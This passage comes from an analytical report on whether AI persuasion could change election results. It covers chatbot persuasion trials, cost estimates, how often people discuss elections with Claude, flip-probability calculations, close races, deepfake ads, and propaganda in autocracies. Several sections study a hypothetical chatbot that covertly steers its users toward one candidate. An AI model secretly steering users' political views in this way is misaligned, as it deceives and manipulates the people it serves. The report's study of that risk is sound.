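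Other features of the study limited the chatbot's persuasiveness. The researchers deliberately gave it restrained instructions and hadn't trained the models to be more persuasive, which a determined company could do. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the trial began, less time than many people have spent with their usual chatbot. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

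Nobody knows how long the covert effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because there was so little effect to follow.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can build its own chatbot and pay to bring people to it, instead of hiding its argument in someone else's. Estimates by Chen and colleagues suggest this is cheaper than ordinary campaigning, but the comparison depends heavily on one assumption.

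The advertising figure starts from a survey experiment in which a video raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points a month later. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would survive if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues applied the lowest to the 5-point effect, which means the advertisement persuades one viewer in 2,000. At $50 per 1,000 viewings, that comes to $100 per person persuaded.

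For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive, so that 20 conversations persuade one person. They tried three ways of getting people to talk:

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

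If the same calculation uses the experts' median of 14%, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots cost seven to ten times as much. Chen and colleagues had reasons for choosing 1%, including the near-zero effects in field experiments and experts' tendency to overestimate persuasion. But they didn't reduce the chatbot's estimated effect at all, even though they noticed that people who arrived through Meta engaged less than the paid survey-takers. The estimates therefore don't establish which method is cheaper. They also count anyone who comes to support the tuition policy as a persuaded voter, and changing a presidential vote is harder.

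The evidence on reach involves less guesswork. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at that rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded people, fewer than 1 in 2,000 of those who saw the advertisement. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising would persuade an estimated 21,000 people. That is fewer than the Meta total, but a campaign can buy YouTube views more easily than it can buy people's willingness to argue with a chatbot.

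More persuasive models would bring the price down, since each conversation would change more minds. They wouldn't make people any keener to start one.

### How often people talk to chatbots about elections

The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't need to recruit an audience, so reach depends on how often users bring up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, during one week in late September. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day.

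| Share of US conversations with Claude | Late September 2026 | Election Day, 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | over 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% | no figure |

About 25 conversations would make up 0.01% of a sample of 250,000. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), 0.01% was the upper end of Anthropic's confidence interval, so the true share could be lower. The September figures also rely on Claude to sort the conversations. Anthropic has it read each one in a sample and answer a fixed set of questions.

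A small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. The chatbot in the basic income trial raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations with the covert group, but 60% of the group had at least one such conversation. Even so, requests for voting advice are rare. Participants in the trial averaged 64 conversations over eight weeks. At a rate of 0.01% of conversations, someone who had that many would have less than a 1% chance of asking for voting advice even once.

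Claude's users are also a small group, about 4% of American adults each week in April 2026, according to surveys by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. People who use other chatbots may talk about politics more or less often than Claude's users do. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, notes that about half of American adults now use chatbots but that pollsters rarely ask about political use.

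### What would make the effects grow?

The simplest change would be for more people to turn to chatbots for political news and voting advice. They would then be choosing to receive what the chatbot says about politics, and a biased chatbot wouldn't have to introduce the subject into unrelated conversations.

Political use of chatbots already rises sharply around elections. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compared states that held primaries in May 2026 with states that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The increase before the general election was much larger, with conversations about elections or voting rising from about 1 in 200 in late September to more than 1 in 20 on Election Day. This timing would suit a persuader, because the effect would have little time to fade before people voted. But a seasonal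 peak doesn't show that people are relying on chatbots for politics more each year, and Anthropic's figures include no comparable share from an earlier general election.

Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where the candidates stood, and didn't ask Claude to choose for them. In the spring, only 3% of political conversations had ended in advice or a recommendation. Even without recommending anyone, a chatbot can favour one candidate through the facts it chooses to give.

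Some voters do ask chatbots for a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which of them best matched his values. In response, campaign strategists are publishing more material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points, in the hope of more favorable answers. Campaigns could influence voters this way without the AI company's help. Velez and colleagues didn't test this, but they think that biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they measured.

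Anthropic found that requests for help with a decision were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. The survey experiments suggest that a conversation also has the most effect in these kinds of vote. If chatbots start to measurably affect real votes, the effect will probably appear there before it appears in a presidential race.

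## How often are elections close enough for AI to decide them, and has it done so?

Nobody has shown that AI decided a democratic election, although many important ones have been close enough for a small shift in votes to change the winner. Under fairly generous assumptions, a popular chatbot that secretly favoured one candidate would have about a 1.5% chance of changing the result of an evenly matched race, and a much smaller chance in a lopsided one. Such a small shift in votes would be almost impossible to detect afterwards, so the lack of a proven case is less reassuring than it sounds.

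### Working out the flip probability

In a hypothetical election with a million voters, 30% use the same chatbot. Half of those users oppose the candidate its answers favour, and the answers persuade 1 in 100 of these opponents, or 1,500 people, to switch to that candidate. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. If the chatbot had instead brought out 1,500 supporters who would have stayed at home, the margin would have moved by about half as much.

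One in 100 is close to the field estimate for hidden persuasion about basic income, but is probably too high for a choice between two famous candidates.

An extra 0.3 points changes the winner only if the favoured candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 0.3 points. How likely is a near miss of that size? Suppose forecasters think the race is even, but their forecasts of the margin have a standard deviation of 8 points, so that about two times in three the result lands within 8 points of a tie. If the possible margins follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the chance of landing in a narrow band is roughly the width of the band times the height of the curve there. Statisticians call that height the probability density. For an even race, it is:

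density at a tie = 1 ÷ (8 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.05 per point

The flip probability is then 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

Suppose forecasters expect the favoured candidate to lose by 15 points. A tie is then far out in the tail of the curve, where the density is e^(−15² ÷ (2 × 8²)), or about 0.17, times its peak. The flip probability falls to about 0.26%. It is the same if forecasters expect the candidate to win by 15 points, because they will rarely need the help.

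| Situation | Shift in margin (points) | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even race, 30% of voters use the chatbot | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| Same, but forecasts have the favoured side losing by 5 points | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Same, but forecasts have the favoured side losing by 15 points | 0.3 | 0.26% |
| Even race, and a rival's chatbot reaches 20% of voters with the same effect | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Even race, 8% of voters use the chatbot | 0.08 | 0.4% |
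| Even race, 30% use it and 10 in 100 opponents switch | 3 | 15% |

The row with the rival chatbot shows that only the difference between the two sides' effects matters. If both campaigns had equally persuasive chatbots with equal reach, their effects would cancel out on average, however many minds each one changed. A single dominant chatbot with a political bias is therefore more dangerous than many partisan chatbots on opposing sides.

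The persuasive effect is very uncertain. In the basic income trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on votes ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. In an even race, an effect of 3.7 points would give the chatbot a 5.5% chance of changing the result in its candidate's favor, while an effect of −1.6 points would give it a 2.4% chance of making its own candidate lose.

In an even race, this uncertainty hardly changes the average flip probability, which rises almost in proportion to the shift. A 1-in-10 chance of a 10-point effect, and otherwise no effect, gives about the same 1.5% as a certain 1-point effect. In the lopsided race, however, the uncertainty raises the flip probability from 0.26% to 0.36%. A candidate expected to lose by 15 points is more likely to lose by 3 than by a fraction of a point, and only a large shift can reverse a 3-point loss. Someone mainly worried about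 a sudden jump in AI's abilities therefore has reason to worry about a wider range of elections.

The 8-point standard deviation is also a choice, and might suit a race that is months away or has few polls. Just before a well-polled election, 4 points could be more realistic. That would double the flip probability in an even race to 3% and cut it to about 0.003% in the 15-point race. The forecast for the invented country of Arden, where a 0.4-point shift had a 4% chance of deciding the election, had a similarly small standard deviation.

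### How close real elections are

A 1-point shift could have changed the result of many real elections, and a 0.3-point shift could have changed a few. The table below uses official counts for elections up to 2025. The three counts for 2026 were not yet final. The Mississippi figures come from Higham (2026), *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*, and the other two counts come from The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*.

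| Contest | Lead in votes | Winning margin (points) | Switchers needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, US president, 2000 | 537 | 0.009 | 269 |
| Georgia, US president, 2020 | 11,779 | 0.24 | 5,890 |
| Arizona, US president, 2020 | 10,457 | 0.31 | 5,229 |
| Wisconsin, US president, 2020 | 20,682 | 0.63 | 10,342 |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 369,591 | 1.8 | 184,796 |
| Mississippi, US Senate, 2026 | 5,611 | 0.58 | 2,806 |
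| Louisiana, US Senate, 2026 | 25,797 | 1.76 | 12,899 |
| Arkansas 2nd district, US House, 2026 | 4,423 | 1.77 | 2,212 |

Florida alone decided the presidency in 2000. In 2020, Joe Biden won the national vote by 7 million, but if about 21,500 of his voters across Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin had switched to Donald Trump, the Electoral College would have tied 269–269 and the choice would have gone to the House of Representatives. A uniform 0.3-point shift in the margin would have flipped Georgia but just missed Arizona and fallen well short in Wisconsin.

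Close presidential elections are common in the United States. One measure is the winner's margin in the decisive state, the one that carries the winner past the 270 electoral votes needed when states are ranked by margin. In the seven elections from 2000 to 2024, that margin was below 1 point three times (2000, 2016 and 2020) and around 2 points twice (2004 and 2024). Even in a toss-up race, the 8-point forecast gives only a 10% chance of a margin below 1 point, while the 4-point forecast gives about 20%. Seven elections are a small sample, but they suggest that the 4-point forecast is the better model for presidential elections.

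Poland's 1.8-point margin would have been much harder to overcome. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on that contest, between Rafał Trzaskowski and the eventual winner, Karol Nawrocki. If each candidate's chatbot produced half of the gap between the two groups of users, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot moved the margin among its users by about 8 points. To reverse the result, it would have needed to talk to about 22% of Polish voters shortly before they voted. In the field, hidden persuasion had roughly a tenth of the effect of open persuasion. With its effect reduced that much, the chatbot would have failed even if it had reached every voter.

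### When a small shift matters more than the formula suggests

The formula treats an election as one contest between two candidates. Many countries use other systems, in which a small shift in votes can matter even when the race for first place isn't close.

Under proportional representation, parties win seats roughly in line with their votes, so a 0.3-point shift will usually move a seat or two, but it can matter more when a party is near the threshold for entering parliament. In Germany's 2025 election, the party BSW won 4.98% of the vote in the official count, fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament on its party-list vote. If it had got in, the two parties that went on to govern would not have had a majority. Each voter who switched to BSW would have closed the gap by one vote, not two as in a two-party race, because BSW needed a fixed share of the vote, whichever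 party the votes came from.

In two-round elections, the race to reach the runoff is another weak point. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, only about 2,700 votes separated Elena Lasconi, who qualified in second place, from Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. An influence campaign could have accidentally changed who reached the runoff by taking a few thousand more votes from one of them than from the other.

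A biased national chatbot could also affect many American races at once, because they are held on the same day. The Green Papers list nine congressional and statewide races in 2026 with winning margins between 1.76 and 2 points. If smaller margins were equally common, about 11 races would have been decided by less than 0.3 points. Shifting the margins 0.3 points towards one party would have flipped the races it lost by less than that, perhaps five or six. So a chatbot could quite easily decide a race somewhere, even if it is unlikely to decide any particular one.

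A flipped seat may still change very little. Mississippi had the narrowest Senate result of 2026 at the time of Higham's report, but Democrats will hold at least 55 of the 100 seats, including that one, so they would have controlled the Senate without it. By contrast, Republicans owed their majority in the House elected in 2024 to three districts that they won by about 7,300 votes in total.

### Slovakia and Romania

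The two European cases that people cite most often are both weak evidence that AI changed an election result.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party, Smer, beat Progressive Slovakia by 23% to 18%, and Fico became prime minister.

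The margin was about 148,000 votes. If the recording had driven people from Progressive Slovakia to smaller parties or persuaded them to stay at home, the party would have had to lose more than a fifth of its voters this way to change the winner. Direct switches to Smer would have halved the number needed, but a liberal voter disgusted by vote-buying had little reason to choose Fico. Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and the surprise when it lost was due to polling error, not the recording. Exit polls question people who have just voted, and these people voted after the recording came out, so any effect on their votes should already have appeared in the polls.

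Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, came first in Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that used thousands of accounts and paid influencers. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. Georgescu could not stand in the rerun in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won with about 54%.

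The court's ruling does not establish how many votes the campaign moved, or how much of it depended on AI. Most of the published evidence was about how accounts and influencers distributed videos, which a campaign can do with videos made without AI. Suspicion of manipulation still changed who could become president, without anyone having to show its effect on votes. The flip probability leaves out the risk that a court or a losing candidate will act on a belief about AI, whether or not the belief is right.

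### The case that people overestimated AI in 2024

Before the 2024 American election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*. Brookings calls the alarm premature and says it rested on very little evidence.

Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI's influence on the results of the 2023 and 2024 elections was small compared with older forces, including politicians' willingness to lie. They cite voters' long-standing loyalties and evidence that new information tends to change people's beliefs slightly and their votes hardly at all.

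Much of their evidence comes from very large experiments on ordinary advertising. In one, researchers showed 2 million persuadable voters eight months of political advertising on social media and found only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on how people felt about the candidates or whether they voted.

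This is good evidence that AI-made advertisements won't produce landslides. It is less useful for judging the effect of conversations with AI, which neither experiment tested, and it can't rule out a change of winner in a race as close as Georgia's. Simon and Altay also limit their argument to broadly democratic countries.

The best-known incident of the American campaign fits their account. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Biden won that primary by more than 40 points as a write-in candidate. Tech Policy Press adds that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

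### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more openly in the American midterms of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, first counted advertisements made with AI in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), which reported spending of at least $19.7 million on them by late May. By early September, the total was just under $80 million across at least 164 advertisements, according to the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported over $137 million across 220 advertisements by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign.

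These totals are certainly too low. The researchers found the advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own staff's viewing, so they will have missed AI footage that looks like ordinary footage, especially when it carried no disclaimer. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that only 27% of the 220 advertisements carried a disclaimer, and that only 30 states require one in some form.

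Even so, the totals overstate AI's marginal impact. They count all estimated spending on each advertisement, even if AI supplied only a stock image of a handshake, and the campaign would probably have bought the airtime anyway. AI advertisements were also a small part of the market. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put spending on all political advertising at almost $3 billion by 9 August.

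Deepfakes are a stronger case for a real difference, because a campaign can't film an opponent saying something he never said. Rogelberg reports that in the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, thinks such advertisements may influence even voters who recognise them as fake. He also worries that some voters will stop believing anything. Both ideas are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements yet. Such advertisements may also backfire on the advertiser, since 95% of likely voters in a survey that Greenwood cites said it was unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying things he or she never said.

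Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the spending on AI advertisements. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, with their biggest midterm gain in the Senate since 1986. The advertisements may have reduced the Democrats' margin, but they didn't give Republicans a big enough advantage to overcome an unfavourable year.

### How many voters could chatbots have reached?

Unlike advertisements, chatbots reach only people who start a conversation with them. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). If all those chatbots had favored the same side, with the 1-point effect assumed above, the margin would have moved by 0.08 points. That gives a flip probability of 0.4% in an even race, and the real figure would be lower because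 people used chatbots from different companies.

AI reaches many more voters if we count the summaries at the top of search results. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites an American survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. Twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. A summary of a few lines is unlikely to persuade as well as a conversation, although none of these studies measured the difference. Only 1% of the people surveyed called AI their most credible source of election information.

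The questions people ask also limit persuasion. Bode and Groome describe research in which people talking to Grok and ChatGPT, like Claude's users, asked for facts much more often than they asked whom to vote for. An audit of several AI systems found that most answers about when, where and how to vote were 92% to 95% accurate, with more mistakes in Spanish than in English. Such mistakes could cause people to lose their votes without any persuasion. The lost votes would mostly cancel out between the parties if the mistakes were spread evenly, but might not if they were concentrated among Spanish speakers.

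Campaigns have begun to run their own chatbots. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. It is also hard to get people to talk to them. In the recruitment test by Chen and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar to chat had a conversation, and about 1 in 20 conversations changed someone's mind about policy.

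If all 964,000 voters in Mississippi's Senate race had seen that advertisement, and changing a vote were as easy as changing a view on college tuition, the chatbot would have won over about 430 of them. That would have moved the margin by about 850 votes, less than a sixth of the 5,611 that separated the candidates. A campaign would have needed a much better way to get voters talking to its chatbot before the chatbot's persuasiveness could affect the result.

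### Foreign influence operations

On 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two covert campaigns that had used ChatGPT. One came from Russia and the other from Iran, and both hid behind fake people or institutions.

The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian operation ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

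AI did little of the persuading in the Russian case. The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly didn't see them using it to make campaign material. Antoniuk adds that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by its employees. The operation's strength was its fake institution and the real people who worked for it in good faith. The operators could have run much the same operation without AI, though they would have spent more time on paperwork.

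*Bot Mutiny* also says that OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence campaign spreads, and that this was the highest rating of any operation the company had disrupted. An earlier Russian campaign, built around a fake think tank, had reached only the low end of Category 3. Most of its posts drew few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The scale measures only spread, so even a high rating doesn't show whether anyone voted differently. The operators' reports to their superiors aren't reliable evidence of that either, because the operators have strong reasons to exaggerate.

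OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own models. It can't detect when a government runs a freely available model on its own computers, so the known cases may be those where the operators were careless.

### Why the record can't settle the question

A narrow margin like Mississippi's shows only how large an effect would have been enough to change the result. Showing that AI was decisive would require a separate estimate of how many votes it moved, and that number would have to be larger than the margin. AI would also have to have helped the winner. A Democrat won in Mississippi, so Republican AI advertisements can't have decided that race unless they backfired.

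Florida in 2000 is an example of good evidence that one factor decided an election. Palm Beach County used a confusing ballot, and political scientists later estimated that it caused more than 2,000 people to vote for Pat Buchanan when they meant to vote for Al Gore. They could compare the county with its neighbours, and its election-day votes with absentee votes cast on a different ballot. Their estimate was several times George W. Bush's winning margin of 537 votes. Many other things also moved more than 537 votes that year, so the ballot was one of several decisive causes, as can happen in any close election.

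No such comparison is possible for AI persuasion, because the same chatbots are available in every county. Polls are far too imprecise to detect the 0.3-point shift in the example, since a poll of 1,000 people measures a candidate's lead only to within about 6 points either way.

A randomised experiment could do better, but it would need a very large sample. In the example, the steered chatbot raises the favoured candidate's share among its users by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 157,000 people using the steered chatbot and as many using an ordinary one. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues had 3,160 people in total. Only a company with a popular chatbot could easily run a study that large, and that company might be the one suspected of steering.

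For this reason, the failure to find an effect is strong evidence against large effects but very weak evidence against small ones. If AI had shifted a national vote by 5 points, the results would probably have diverged from the polls enough for researchers to notice, whereas a 0.3-point shift would leave the record looking as it does now. At a 1.5% chance per race, AI would flip about one in 67 evenly matched elections on average, so we shouldn't expect to have seen many flips yet.

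Some evidence may also be missing because campaigns keep their methods private. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising and on voters' social media data from the firm Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders learned this only afterward, and the same could happen with the 2026 midterms.

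## What can persuasion add where the state already controls the media?

If a government already controls most of the news, a more persuasive message probably adds little to its hold on power. The large effects researchers have found came from a change in who was speaking, such as when an independent channel reached people who otherwise had only state television. AI persuasion is more useful to a ruler who is still taking over the media or losing their audience than to one who already has the country's attention.

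### Why an autocrat would bother to persuade

Many autocracies put out propaganda on a large scale, even where the ruler can't lose an election and can use the police against opponents. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) explains this by a change in how dictators rule. Hitler, Stalin and Mao relied on terror and ideology. Newer rulers, such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Vladimir Putin in Russia, have stayed in power largely by convincing people that they are competent and public-spirited, an image that mass violence would damage. Guriev and Treisman call this kind of rule informational autocracy.

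Their data on violence fit this account. Among dictators who took office in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who ever held more than 1,000 political prisoners at once fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. But these figures end in 2015, and V-Dem's more recent count of governments stepping up repression suggests the trend may not have lasted.

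*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) makes the argument formally, assuming that citizens can't observe a ruler's competence directly. They infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what a better-informed elite tells them through independent media. If citizens conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow him. To prevent this, he can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite or equipping the police.

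Cheap AI content would let a dictator produce the same propaganda for less and spend the savings elsewhere. The savings would be small, though, because writers and presenters are probably a small part of what a state spends on staying in power. More convincing propaganda would help him more, but it can't hide empty shops. In the model in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent dictator can survive only if economic shocks are not too large, and propaganda works best when combined with censorship or a bought-off elite. If the model is right, AI would be most useful to a ruler who has already censored or bought off the people who know he is incompetent.

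If everyone knows that any ruler can generate fluent praise of himself with almost no money or effort, a sensible citizen should stop treating such praise as evidence that the ruler is competent.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, offers the rival explanation that propaganda can work as a display of strength. Many Chinese people dislike or mock the state's main television news programme, but the government can still broadcast it nationwide at seven every evening. Viewers can conclude from this that the state could probably also deal with a protest, even if they believe nothing the programme says.

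Huang tested the idea in April 2016 on 598 people recruited through a Chinese crowdsourcing website. One group read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping's tour of state media, another a vicious editorial about a businessman who had criticised the government, and a third a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely ridiculed New Year gala. A control group read no propaganda.

People who read any of the three messages were less willing to protest, by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 (margin of error about 0.055). They also had a lower overall opinion of the country and its government, and were more interested in moving abroad. Opinion didn't improve in any subgroup Huang examined, even among people who believed China needed a strong government. So crude propaganda made people both like the regime less and be less willing to challenge it, at least according to their answers in an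 anonymous survey.

If Huang is right, making propaganda more fluent does little for the ruler, because propaganda deters people by displaying the state's power to impose it on them. AI might even weaken that display if it let anyone produce as much. But the gala report, the blandest of the three texts, reduced willingness to protest by 0.059, nearly as much as the others, with no clear effect on people's opinion of the regime. AI might therefore help a ruler by writing propaganda that deters people without annoying them. The experiment was too small to establish this, and Huang didn't design it to compare the three messages.

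### When only some towns get the channel

Persuasion by broadcasters is easier to study than persuasion by chatbots because hills and weak transmitters keep a channel from reaching some places, so researchers can compare similar towns that do and don't receive it. This is called a natural experiment because the researchers use existing variation instead of creating it.

During Russia's December 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2009) compared places with and without the signal. In the 2011 published version, they estimated that NTV cut the vote for Unity, the government's party, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered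 turnout by 3.8 points.

These effects are very large for a party that won about 23% of the vote nationally, and far larger than any in the American field experiments on campaigning. One likely reason is that Unity was only a few months old, so voters had little else to judge it by. Another is that people without NTV heard mostly the government's side on national television. NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more on pensioners, who watched a lot of television. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

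Radio's effect on Nazi support in Germany reversed after the Nazis took control of broadcasting. Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in signal strength to estimate radio's effect on voting. While the democratic government controlled political news on the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and his government took control of radio. By the election on 5 March, radio was helping the Nazis win votes. Later, it helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

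This is some of the best evidence that persuasion can contribute to authoritarian consolidation, and it comes from the few weeks when the outcome was still open. Even then, persuasion didn't win the Nazis a majority. They took 43.9% of the vote after a campaign in which they also used the police and the stormtroopers, and they then used arrests and emergency powers to complete their takeover.

Russian television in Ukraine was a foreign source competing with domestic ones. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared Ukrainian settlements near the Russian border that could receive Russian analogue television with neighbouring ones that couldn't. In the two national elections of 2014, the signal increased support for pro-Russian politicians overall. Survey data suggested that it had changed people's attitudes, not just turnout.

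That average combines opposite reactions. Russian television persuaded voters who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates, but those already hostile to Russia either didn't move or moved further away. Peisakhin and Rozenas found an increase in total pro-Russian support only because the region already leaned that way. Similarly, Nazi radio's antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there was little.

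People who know a lot about politics, or who already dislike the source, are the hardest to persuade, which makes it difficult for a ruler to convert his critics. According to Guriev and Treisman, highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of the government than the rest of the public, and the ruler has most to fear from what the informed elite might tell everyone else.

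### Uncensored news in Beijing

NTV's effect suggests that outside news should endanger a regime that lets it in. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. In December 2015, they gave randomly chosen students 18 months' free use of a tool to bypass China's internet censorship.

Giving students a tool to bypass censorship had almost no effect on its own. Only 55% of the students who received just the tool activated it, despite repeated reminders, while 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated that account within a week. Among the students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news websites.

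Chen and Yang gave some students both access and encouragement to read foreign news. Two months of newsletters about foreign news sites made no visible difference. They then ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find through the front page of the *New York Times* in Chinese. The quizzes worked, and students kept visiting the site after the payments stopped. Those with access and encouragement spent 3.4 more minutes a week on it than those with access alone, counting students who never activated the tool as zero minutes.

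After 18 months, a few minutes a week had made these students more knowledgeable about censored events, more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. On all outcomes combined, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. More of them planned to go to graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

About 23% of the students who had received encouragement paid to keep the tool at the end. A similar share of those who hadn't received it also paid, or at least intended to, even though they had read almost no foreign news. Many students apparently wanted the tool for Google, social media and entertainment.

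The news didn't spread far, either. If one student learned about a censored event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simple model, Chen and Yang found that censorship could survive even if many more people had access, because few would look for political news and those who did wouldn't share enough of it. But if every student also received the encouragement, the whole student population would become informed.

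The students may have been unusual, since most attended an elite university with a liberal reputation, but they don't seem to have been hiding their views. When Chen and Yang asked directly before the experiment, 68.9% did not say they completely trusted the central government. A method that concealed each person's answer gave 69.7%. Fear of the survey-taker is therefore not always a serious problem in authoritarian countries, though it could be much worse elsewhere or on other questions.

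A regime that controls the media can rely on students' indifference to foreign news, so it doesn't need a persuasive chatbot to keep them from reading it. It does have to worry about anything that gets them into the habit, which a foreign chatbot that answers political questions might do.

### The saturation argument

All this supports the argument that another persuasive message adds little where one side already controls the media. Most people who are open to its propaganda have already been persuaded, and those who aren't have heard it many times and rejected it.

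A simple model shows how this could work. Consider only people whose support for the ruler can change. Each month, state messages win over a share *w* of the doubters, while a share *l* of the supporters lapse because of rising prices, rumours or foreign news. Support settles at the level where the two flows are equal:

share who support the ruler = *w* ÷ (*w* + *l*)

Suppose 5% of a ruler's supporters become doubters each month. A ruler with few media outlets wins over 5% of doubters a month, so his support settles at 50%. If AI makes his messages twice as effective, his support rises 17 points, to 67%. A ruler who dominates the media wins over 40% of doubters a month and already has 89% support. If AI doubles that rate to 80%, his support rises only 5 points, to 94%.

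These rates are invented, and doubling the effect of propaganda is a generous assumption. The gain could also be smaller than 5 points, because the doubters who remain after years of state television are likely to be the most stubborn. But the dominant ruler still needs propaganda, because he would gradually lose supporters if he won over nobody. Propaganda as a whole can therefore be vital to him even when improving it adds little.

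Guriev and Treisman find that censorship makes propaganda more valuable. This can be true even when repetition makes each additional message less useful, because silencing critics can make each message more believable.

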